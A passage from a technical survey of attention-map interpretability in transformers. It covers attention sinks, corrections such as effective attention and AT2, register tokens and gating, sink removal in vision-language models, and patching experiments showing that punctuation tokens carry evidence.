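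The comparison ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. On GSM8K texts, contribution weights identified both the important and the unimportant tokens best at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst. Taking length into account helped, and taking direction into account brought the largest improvement. The main test protected sinks from removal. Without that protection, removing the tokens with the most attention broke the models immediately. Because the test removes internal vectors, it shows which positions the model read, not which words the evidence came from.

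Direction matters more than length for ordinary tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, attention alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution weights, attention times length for 58%, and attention times direction for 83%. On average, the first token received 71% of the attention but contributed 14%, a net figure in which positive and negative contributions may partly cancel. The correction was weaker in the 1B Llama model, where the first token's contribution was still 24%.

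Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested whether sinks are inert by shrinking only the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B Llama model. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. The sink's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), and Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that it cancels the drift from many small, irrelevant attention weights. BOS may therefore matter to the model's predictions even when its corrected score is low.

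### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proved that many sets of attention weights give the same output. This led to a different correction, called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Sun and Marasović (2021) worked out how to compute it and tested it at scale in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*.

Let $A$ be a head's attention matrix and $V$ the matrix of its value vectors, with one row per token. In a long enough text, some non-zero sets of weights $z$ satisfy $zV = 0$. Effective attention subtracts the projection of each row of $A$ onto the space of all such $z$:

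$$A^{\perp} = A - P(A), \qquad A^{\perp}V = AV$$

The result is the set of weights that gives the same output with the smallest sum of squares. Some of these weights can be negative or greater than one.

Suppose the constructed head had only one dimension, with values of 0.1 for BOS, 4 for "hates" and 2 for the comma. Its output is 0.585. The effective weights are about 0.003, 0.117 and 0.058, which produce the same output with almost no weight on BOS. This is also a weakness, because the head gave BOS a weight of 0.85, and effective attention reassigns that token's contribution to others whose vectors can produce the same output. When a text has fewer tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT), the method usually changes nothing.

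Sun and Marasović trained BERT-base on five language tasks and used an image classifier to sort the attention matrices by their visual pattern. Vertical stripes appear when most positions attend to the same token, usually a separator or the classification token. On question–answer pairs, the share of matrices with vertical stripes fell from 27.9% to 5.1% under effective attention. On single sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%, perhaps because those sentences average just 19 tokens. Effective attention generally gave less weight to separators and punctuation and more to linguistic features. It is slow to compute because it needs a singular value decomposition of $V$ for each of BERT-base's 144 heads.

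The two corrections give different results for the classification token. It contributed little when measured by vector lengths, but effective attention left its weight about the same. Sun and Marasović note this conflict but don't resolve it. It may be due more to the models than to the methods. Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT as it came from pretraining, while Sun and Marasović trained it further to predict labels from the state at the classification token, which encourages the model to store evidence there. Running both methods on the same trained model would show whether the difference in training explains the conflict.

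### Fitting attention to ablation results

All of these corrections work within a head or a layer, so someone still has to decide how much each of the model's hundreds of heads should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let ablation results decide. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for head $h$ in layer $l$ and scores a token or passage $s$ as

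$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}^{(l,h)}_s$$

where $\bar{a}^{(l,h)}_s$ is the attention that the head gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response.

For each of 2,000 examples, the training procedure draws 32 random sets of tokens, each covering half of the context. It blocks all attention to each set in every layer and measures how the probability of the original response changes. It then fits the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens track those probabilities as closely as possible.

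In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini was given a football report and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It answered 21 yards. A head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to unrelated parts of the report. Attention averaged over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2's attribution map was close to the one computed from 256 ablations of that particular text.

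Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients, and a linear model fitted separately to each example using 32 to 256 ablations. They measured how much deleting the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences lowered the log-probability of the response, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities under random deletions. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients and roughly matched the linear models fitted with many ablations. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

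AT2 requires about 64,000 forward passes once per model. Each explanation then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute attention weights. The separate linear models need at least 32 forward passes per explanation for similar quality, so AT2 uses less computation overall after roughly 2,000 explanations. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages among many distractors, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers.

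AT2 handles BOS easily, because it scores only the context and can give a low coefficient to heads that are mostly idle. Formatting tokens inside the context are harder to correct for, because a single coefficient rescales a whole head. In the constructed head, "hates" would keep exactly twice the comma's score, whatever their value vectors contain. Evidence that moves through a carrier token is harder still. If the word "never" affects the response only through a comma, hiding "never" changes the response, but the response's direct attention to "never" may be close to zero in every head, and then no choice of coefficients can raise its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights capture only first-order effects of removal and miss interactions between input tokens.

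They also note that attention helps produce the whole predicted distribution. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so the scores for "cat" will partly reflect evidence for "dog".

### Fitting attention to human highlights

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a network called ExpNet on a different signal, the words that people highlight to justify a label. For each token, ExpNet takes the attention from the classification token to that token, and from that token to the classification token, in each of the 12 heads in BERT-base's last layer. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the token is important.

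HateXplain, a set of hateful and offensive posts, already had human highlights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet highlighted the training sets for SST-2 and CoLA, a set of sentences with grammatical errors, and people annotated the test sets. Mihaila trained on two datasets at a time and tested on the third. The baselines were random marking and 12 established methods, including SHAP, integrated gradients, attention rollout and several kinds of relevance propagation. The table gives F1 scores against the human highlights.

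| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |

ExpNet is also fast. It explained 13.9 texts per second, compared with 19.2 for raw attention, 1.1 for SHAP and 0.12 for LIME, which fits a simple model to thousands of altered copies of each text.

ExpNet's large gain on CoLA is partly an artefact. Every established method had to mark 15 tokens per sentence, which was nearly the whole sentence, so recall was close to 1 and precision about 0.2. ExpNet had no minimum. On a measure that does not depend on a cut-off, some gradient methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

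A bigger problem when checking a model is that agreement with people measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Annotators highlight slurs and strong adjectives because those words justify the label to people. If BERT had based its decision on an irrelevant name, or on a full stop whose representation summarised the sentence, a well-trained ExpNet would still tend to highlight the slur. ExpNet can therefore remove formatting tokens from an attribution map without any evidence that the model ignored them. AT2's coefficients at least have to predict what happens when a token is removed.

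### Why the comma should stay on the map

The quickest correction is to delete every formatting token from the map and rescale the rest to 100%. This discards no evidence when the token is a BOS token in first position, but a comma can hold evidence from earlier words. Suppose the constructed example comes from a text that begins "Although he never hates a film," and the comma's state holds the word "never". Deleting the comma gives "hates" 100% of the credit, so the explanation suggests the opposite of what the text says.

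Rescaling also overstates the contribution of heads that attend mostly to BOS and do little else. If a head puts 99% of its attention on BOS and 1% on "film", rescaling would give "film" 100%. It is safer to add up the weighted vectors over all heads and then convert to shares, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone do.

Even a well-corrected score for the comma doesn't show what information the head took from that position. A share of 17% means that the head added a vector of length 0.1 from the comma's position. The share would be the same whether the vector encoded "never", a summary of the whole clause, or a constant unrelated to the text. Vector length, direction and head coefficients all score the positions that a head attends to, so none of them can attribute the comma's 17% to the words it came from. To do that, the engineer has to trace what the comma attended to in earlier layers.

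## Removing attention sinks from the model or from its attention maps

Rescaling attention scores doesn't change the model. Someone who can retrain the model or edit its activations can instead give the sink its own token, let heads switch off without a sink, or change the keys that attract the attention. The extra token is best known from image models, where a sink is easy to see because the attention map of a photograph shows high attention on a patch of empty sky.

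### Register tokens in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many have a classification token, and the usual attention map shows how much that token attends to each patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found bright spots on blank background in the maps of most modern models. In the largest version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, they traced the spots to a small group of patches with very long final state vectors. About 2.37% of patches had vectors with a length above 150, while most others were below 100.

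Unlike BOS, these high-norm patches carry information about the image. A classifier that saw a single high-norm patch named the type of aircraft in a picture with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch and 87.3% from the classification token. High-norm patches hold less information about their own location, which a linear probe identified 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary patches. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a patch of sky can attend to the aeroplane, lose much of its own content and become a carrier token for the whole image. Highlighting that patch in an attribution map wrongly suggests that the sky itself was the evidence, but deleting it from the map discards the evidence it carries from elsewhere in the image.

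Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training and discarded them at the output, which eliminated the high-norm patches. One register was enough to clean the attention maps, although they used four in most experiments. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification test, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Its score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but that of another model, OpenCLIP, fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

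Registers move the attribution problem to tokens outside the image patches. The classification token can still get information about the aeroplane through a register, and a map that shows only patches leaves out that route. A complete explanation would also score the registers and trace what they attended to.

### Adding registers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer of OpenCLIP drive the high-norm patches. To find such neurons, they averaged each neuron's activation at the high-norm patches of many images and kept the neurons with the highest averages. They then appended a token of zeros to the input, copied each selected neuron's peak activation to it, and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the new token. When they zeroed the neurons without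 adding a token, ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the model needs those activations on some token.

They could also move the high norm onto any patch they chose, which let them test causally what happens to the patch's content. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, can mistake an object for whatever is named by a word written on it. Moving the high norm onto the written word cut the success rate of attacks that exploit this from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the word did, so later layers had evidently lost most of what the patch showed.

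Jiang and colleagues judged the attention maps by how well they overlapped with annotated outlines of the object. The overlap rose from 34.7 to 40.0 in OpenCLIP and from 38.3 to 38.9 in DINOv2. The version of DINOv2 trained with registers scored only 33.9, below the version without them, though it classified more pixels correctly. So two measures of how good a map looks ranked these versions differently. Both also measure plausibility rather than accuracy, since a model that recognises boats by the water around them would get a low score for an accurate map.

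### Which image models need registers, and what registers hold

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments on more models. Darcet and colleagues had seen high-norm patches only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. The new study also found them in small OpenCLIP and DeiT3 models, but not in the original DINO or in the small and base versions of DINOv2. In DINOv2-Large, some bright spots in the attention map fell on patches with ordinary norms, so a search for high-norm patches can miss a sink.

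The contents of high-norm patches also varied between models. In PVT, a design that reduces the image's resolution in stages, a high-norm patch's position could be predicted from its contents with 100% accuracy, and high-norm patches were worse than ordinary ones for classifying the image (63.5% against 69.3%). DINOv2 showed the opposite pattern. Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only on DINOv2, because the other models had no public versions trained with them, so it is unknown whether registers would help PVT.

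Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, reached a different view of what high-norm patches hold. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a state into a few active features, on DINOv2-small. Register features mostly corresponded to objects and other high-level concepts, while high-norm patch features mostly corresponded to texture and background. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17%, while removing the five most active patch features lowered it by 0.31%.

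Two problems weaken this comparison. Removing the five *least* active register features did nearly as much damage, 47.05%, so the damage hardly depended on what the features represented. Varma and colleagues suggest that the registers fail together. Neutralising one register barely mattered, but neutralising a second cut the similarity by about half. The choice of model is a bigger problem, because both earlier studies reported no clear high-norm patches in DINOv2-small. Varma and colleagues still took the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, so the 0.31% may describe ordinary background.

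### Letting a language model's heads switch off

In a language model, a learned sink term lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add one learned number $b$ per head to the softmax, in the form that *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(z_{im})}, \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

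If $b$ is 5 and ten tokens all score 0, the tokens together get 6% of the attention and the other 94% goes to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that GPT-OSS discards the sink's share without rescaling the rest. Su and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a term like $b$.

The term weakens first-token sinks but doesn't eliminate them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing it in a 10.5-billion-parameter pilot model. In some heads the learned term took most of the unneeded attention, while in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not improve consistently, and the developers left the term out of their final design. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* hypothesizes that BOS keeps a role in GPT-OSS because the learned term has no value vector. A head therefore can't use the term to add a constant bias, and the model may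 still rely on massive activations at BOS to do so.

Gated attention lets the head compute its usual output and then turns that output down. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply the output by a gate that depends on the state at the current position:

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O, \qquad g_i = \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

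The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps each entry of $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the mean largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved slightly, from 6.03 to 5.76.

The variants that worked less well support the no-op account of sinks. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the first token received 45.1% of the attention. With a gate that did not depend on the input, it received 36.4%. Gating the value vectors instead of the head's output reduced the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token, so a sink does not require a massive activation.

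Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, compared several of these changes in models with 340 million parameters after a short training run. Their own method, softpick, replaces the softmax with

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{z_{ij}} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_{m \le i} |e^{z_{im}} - 1|}$$

so any token with a score of zero or less gets no attention. "Sink rate" is the percentage of heads that give the first token more than 20% of their attention on average.

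| Attention mechanism | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 47.97 | 270.5 |
| Sink term fixed at $b = 0$ | 24.38 | 83.9 |
| Learned sink term | 19.34 | 106.6 |
| Gated attention | 5.00 | 49.1 |
| Softpick | 0.02 | 59.1 |

Softpick removes attention sinks almost completely, but larger models perform worse with it. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model using Softpick scored 43.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, while one using softmax scored 49.4%.

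Diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once over repeated steps, have attention sinks that move from step to step. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, added a token to these models that every other token can attend to but that attends only to itself. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on an easy science test rose from 65.5% to 68.2%, whereas adding gates to the same model cut it to 53.0%. Unlike an image register, the extra token can safely be left off an attention map, because it never receives information from the prompt.

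Raw attention weights can still mislead after any of these changes. Suppose two heads have identical attention maps, with 80% of the weight on "France", but their gates are 0.9 and 0.02. If the value vectors are equally long, the first head adds 45 times as much. In an ordinary model, a large weight on BOS would have shown that the second head was nearly idle. With a learned sink term, rescaling the visible weights to 100% exaggerates any head that gave most of its attention to that term, just as rescaling after dropping BOS does. Attribution scores for these models should include the gate and leave the visible weights unrescaled.

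### Removing image sinks from a vision-language model

Most deployed models have neither gates nor a sink term, so an edit that needs no retraining is attractive. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested such an edit on ten vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. They used V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large images, where a box marks each object. They defined an image sink as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times its uniform share of the attention to the image.

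Each model also had a text sink, the text token that the question attended to most. It was the first token in the Qwen3 and Mistral language models, a newline in the system prompt in Qwen2.5, and a chat-template turn marker in Gemma 4. Seven of the ten models had strong image sinks. The strength of these sinks seems to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but use different language models, and image sinks received 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other.

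An image sink turned out to be an image token whose key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured this with a cosine similarity, after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$ from both:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \cos\big(k_j - \bar{k},\; k_t - \bar{k}\big)$$

Here $k_t$ is the text sink's key. This measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models, while the length of the state, key or value worked in only some of them.

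Two interventions showed that the direction causes the attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing it from the sinks' keys cut their share of the image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction cut it only to 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share from almost nothing to 97%.

The full edit flags image tokens with a similarity above 0.5 and moves their component along the text sink's direction, $\hat{u}$, to the median for image tokens:

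$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle - \text{median}_m \langle k_m, \hat{u}\rangle\big)\,\hat{u}$$

It does not change the queries or values. It skips any layer where more than 2% of the image tokens exceed the threshold. The table gives percentages before and after the edit for the four models with strong image sinks and full attention in every layer.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Top image token lies in the box | Question's attention on the text sink | Same answer as before |
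|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 → 4 | 0 → 47 | 57 → 67 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 → 5 | 0 → 41 | 54 → 68 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34 → 5 | 0 → 72 | 44 → 65 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57 → 2 | 0 → 16 | 40 → 51 | 97 |

The freed attention went back to the text sink, which is why the title calls it borrowed. The object gained no attention and ranked first only because the sinks no longer outranked it. Accuracy changed by at most three points. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they had held 29% to 77% of the image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

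Simpler fixes did worse. Deleting every image token above the 100-times threshold from the finished map recovered less than half of the improvement in the Qwen3-based models, partly because it missed weaker sinks. In the three models without strong image sinks, between 25% and 86% of the tokens above that threshold lay inside the box, so deleting them removed the object. Spreading the sinks' attention over the rest of the image raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B, but accuracy stayed about the same.

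Weighting attention by vector length may not be enough either. The sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. But a token with 1,000 times the uniform share of attention and a vector a tenth as long still scores 100 times as high as a typical image token. For comparison, tokens on the object receive roughly 10 to 100 times the uniform share.

The edit fails in Gemma 4. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, so the question tokens in those layers are too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens act as sinks there instead. Their value vectors have ordinary length, and they supply most of the attention output. Editing their keys barely changed the attention map but did change the model's predictions. So an image sink can contribute almost nothing in one model and be essential in another, even when the attention maps look alike.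 Even in Gemma 4, the sinks may supply a constant bias rather than information about the image. Measuring how much their value vectors vary between images would help show which they supply.

In the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, the edit created a new sink in an early layer, which lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought accuracy back to 65%, about what the original model scored on a second run.

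### Whether the cleaner maps are more faithful

Most of these studies judged attention maps by appearance, or didn't judge them at all and measured how well the model performed.

| Study | How it judged the maps | What else it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | By eye | Probes, accuracy, object discovery |
| Jiang and colleagues | Overlap with object outlines | Accuracy, moving the high norm |
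| Baxevanakis and colleagues | By eye | Probes, accuracy |
| Varma and colleagues | By eye | Removing features |
| Qiu and colleagues | Attention on the first token | Perplexity, accuracy |
| Zuhri and colleagues | Sink rate, by eye | Perplexity, accuracy |
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Position of the sink | Accuracy |
| Zhang, Martin and colleagues | Top token inside the object's box | Effect of removing sinks, accuracy with a crop |

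Zhang, Martin and colleagues came closest to testing faithfulness. Their edit shows that the sinks contributed little to the answers in four models, because the answers hardly changed without them. It does not show that the tokens now at the top of the map contributed more. The box marks where the object is, but the model may have relied on something else.

They also used the maps to choose a region to enlarge. When a model became uncertain during its reasoning, the software cropped the region with the most attention and gave it to the model as a second image. Across the seven models tested with both maps, crops from the cleaned map raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for crops from the raw map. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the raw map's crop missed the object in 78% of cases, and the cleaned map's crop missed it in 10%. This is good evidence that the cleaned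 map is better for finding the object. But a crop can help by supplying detail that the model missed the first time, so the gain does not show what the original answer depended on.

One experiment resembles a deletion test. It kept only the half or the quarter of image tokens that received the most attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, ranked by either the raw map or the cleaned one. Accuracy was 73% in every case, and the answers were identical. The test therefore showed no difference between the maps, perhaps because even a quarter of the tokens contained enough information to answer the questions. Removing the few highest-ranked tokens from the unedited model, once for each map, would be a harder test.

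## Testing whether punctuation and other formatting tokens carry evidence

A comma with a high corrected score may hold evidence from earlier words, or it may add the same vector whatever those words were. An engineer can find out which by changing the comma's internal state. For example, two prompts could be identical except that one begins "Although he never hates a film," and the other begins "Although he always hates a film,". The engineer runs both, then runs the first again with the comma's state copied from the second. If the answer moves towards the second prompt's answer, the comma was carrying the difference between "never" and "always".

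This kind of activation patching clearly separates tokens that carry evidence from first-position attention sinks. A BOS token has the same state in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, however much attention it receives. Ablation separates them less clearly, because removing BOS can also change the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, pair two ablations. Their necessity test ablates only the tokens in question, and their sufficiency test keeps only those tokens and ablates all the others. Let $h_S$ be the states of a set of tokens $S$ after some layer, $h_{\bar S}$ the states of all other tokens, and $r$ whatever replaces an ablated state. The losses in the two tests are

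$$N(S) = f(x) - f(x;\, h_S \leftarrow r), \qquad K(S) = f(x) - f(x;\, h_{\bar S} \leftarrow r)$$

The tokens are necessary if $N(S)$ is large and sufficient if $K(S)$ is close to zero. In an idealised case, the two tests give these results:

| Token | Ablate only this token | Keep only this token |
|---|---|---|
| Sole carrier of the evidence | Output fails | Output survives |
| One of two carriers with the same evidence | Output survives | Output survives |
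| Source token whose evidence has already moved on | Output survives | Output fails |
| Sink without evidence | Output may suffer | Output fails |

The necessity test alone would miss a comma's evidence if the next full stop also carries it. Later layers can also partly compensate for an ablation, so a small effect is weak evidence that a token was unimportant.

Each result applies only to the layer tested. Ablating "never" after the first layer may change the model's answer, while ablating it after layer 20 has no effect because its evidence has already moved to the comma.

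The simplest choice of $r$ is zero, but all-zero states rarely if ever occur in training. A zeroed token also stays in the softmax. If its key is zero, its score is zero, so it still has an attention weight of $e^0 = 1$ before normalisation. Replacing the state with its average over many texts is less disruptive, because this keeps whatever is constant about commas and removes only what varies from text to text.

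### Freezing the attention weights

A token's state supplies both a key and a value, so patching a comma's state can change how much attention the comma receives as well as what it adds. Suppose a head gives the original comma 40% of its attention. The patched comma has a different key, and its share drops to 5%. Its new value vector then has an eighth of the influence it would have had at the original share, and the other 35% goes to words that still hold the original evidence. The comma would therefore appear to hardly matter.

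To prevent this, experimenters record the attention weights in the original run and reuse them in the patched run, so the heads weight the comma's new content exactly as they weighted the old. However, freezing the attention weights hides any influence the comma has through its key. For example, a separator that determines which numbers later heads average could look unimportant.

### The summarization motif

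In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) were the first to show in detail that punctuation carries evidence. The model collects sentiment at a token that has none of its own, and later attention heads read it there, a pattern they call the summarization motif.

Ordinary words, not just formatting tokens, can carry evidence from elsewhere in the text. The researchers first saw this when GPT-2 small had to complete short film reviews that ended "This movie is". Some attention heads moved sentiment straight from words such as "horrible" to the last position, but two others first wrote it to the word "movie", where later heads picked it up.

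Commas mattered more in a harder task. In each story, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ended with a line such as "John feels very", and Tigges and colleagues measured the difference between the logits for "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do the task. Several of its heads attended mainly to the comma after John's preference, even when the researchers weighted attention by vector length.

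They then froze the attention weights and replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma, with the comma unchanged | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the full effect, so about half of the evidence reached later positions directly from the words and half through the commas. Deleting the commas from an attribution map of this story would discard about half of the measured effect.

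Punctuation seemed to matter more when the evidence was farther back in the text. Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it, such as a description of John's red hat. They then compared the effect of patching the full stops with that of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
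|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. This does not prove that the full stops gained influence, because the ratio would also rise if the phrases lost influence. The starting ratio of 0.29 is also far below the roughly equal split for commas, perhaps because a second clause followed each comma in the original stories and already added some distance.

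### From 38 points to 76%

The remaining test used real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They had already found a sentiment direction, a single direction $\hat u$ in the residual stream along which positive and negative texts differ. Directional ablation removes that component and leaves the rest of the state alone. In its simplest form:

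$$x \leftarrow x - \langle x, \hat u \rangle\, \hat u$$

| Ablation | Loss of accuracy | Loss of logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 38 points | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18 points | 18% |
| Whole comma state, replaced by the average comma | 19 points | 17% |
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1% | under 1% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two losses as 76% and 36% because it expresses them as shares of above-chance accuracy. Guessing between positive and negative would be right half the time, so the model had 50 points to lose. It lost 38 of them (76%) when the direction was ablated everywhere and 18 (36%) when it was ablated only at commas. Commas account for 18 of the 38 points, which the abstract calls "nearly half".

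By logit difference, commas account for only about a quarter of the effect (18 of 71), so "a quarter to a half" is a fairer summary than "nearly half". Accuracy can give a different share because it changes only when a review's classification flips between positive and negative, and a modest shift can flip many close cases.

In the third row of the table, replacing the entire comma state did about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along that direction. The random-direction controls show that not just any disturbance would have had the same effect. A useful further control would ablate the sentiment direction at an equal number of neutral words, to test whether commas are special or just one of many places where sentiment accumulates.

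### Full stops and question marks in a reasoning task

Chauhan and colleagues got much less consistent results. They used RuleTaker, a set of small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", each labelled true, false or unknown. GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model were right only 27% to 45% of the time, so the team first trained each one as a three-way classifier, which raised accuracy to between 93% and 96%.

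They then zeroed states one layer at a time. Full stops and question marks together were necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. They also tested the two separately in GPT-2. The table lists the layers, counted from 0, in which each passed.

| GPT-2 small | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 4 and 7–11 | 4 and 7–11 |
| Full stops | 0–4 | 7 |

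The question mark's result in layers 7 to 11 is probably weak evidence about punctuation. Layer 11 is the last, so no later attention layer can move information between positions. If the model still answers correctly when only the question mark's state is kept through that layer, the label must come from that state. The example prompts end in a question mark, so it is the only position that can attend to the whole puzzle. Chauhan and colleagues don't state which position the classifier reads, but any final token, even a word, should pass both tests in those layers. The result does show that the needed information had reached the question mark by layer 7. Adding a neutral word after the question mark would test whether the question mark itself is special.

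The same explanation doesn't fit the other models. In the last layers of DeepSeek and Gemma, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, which is odd if the classifier reads a single position. The classifier may have read these models differently.

It is puzzling that full stops are sufficient in layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark in that layer. But a full stop before the question cannot attend to it, so it can hold the facts about Harry but not what was asked about him. Either the prompts contained a full stop after the question, or the high accuracy has another source.

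In layer 4, the question mark alone was enough for a correct answer, yet zeroing the full stops ruined the answer even with the question mark intact. Chauhan and colleagues suspected that the ordinary words diluted the question mark. To test this, they zeroed the full stops and kept the question mark plus a varying share of the other tokens. Accuracy was high when they kept one in 15 of the other tokens and fell as they raised the share to four in five.

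So the full stops may have been necessary at that layer for a reason other than the evidence they held. If they act as attention sinks, zeroing them would push attention onto ordinary words, and the question mark would take in irrelevant vectors from those words. This is speculative, but it shows why testing whether a token is necessary by zeroing it can't establish by itself that the token carries evidence.

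Patching gives better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the state at the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, about 20% of answers followed the replacement in most layers, but about 60% did in layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked in layer 4. In both models, patching the words of the first sentence lost much of its effect by about the same layer, which is consistent with their evidence having moved to the full stop. *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, by Chauhan and Geiger, had earlier reported that full stops gather information about rules and sentences in GPT-2.

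In DeepSeek, the first full stop carried evidence, although zeroing showed punctuation to be both necessary and sufficient in only one layer. Patching the same full stop in Gemma had a negligible effect, which makes Gemma's negative result more convincing.

It is unclear why the models differ. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that small models with short context windows rely more on compression. But they retrained all of GPT-2's parameters and used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the other two. Full retraining may have allowed larger changes to how GPT-2 stores facts. The sufficiency test may also give misleadingly low scores for models that depend on a first-token sink, because keeping only the punctuation also zeroes the sink.

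### Removing punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much earlier text can be recovered from a single token. They combine the token's states from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and train a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding words from it. The score is the reconstruction loss:

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

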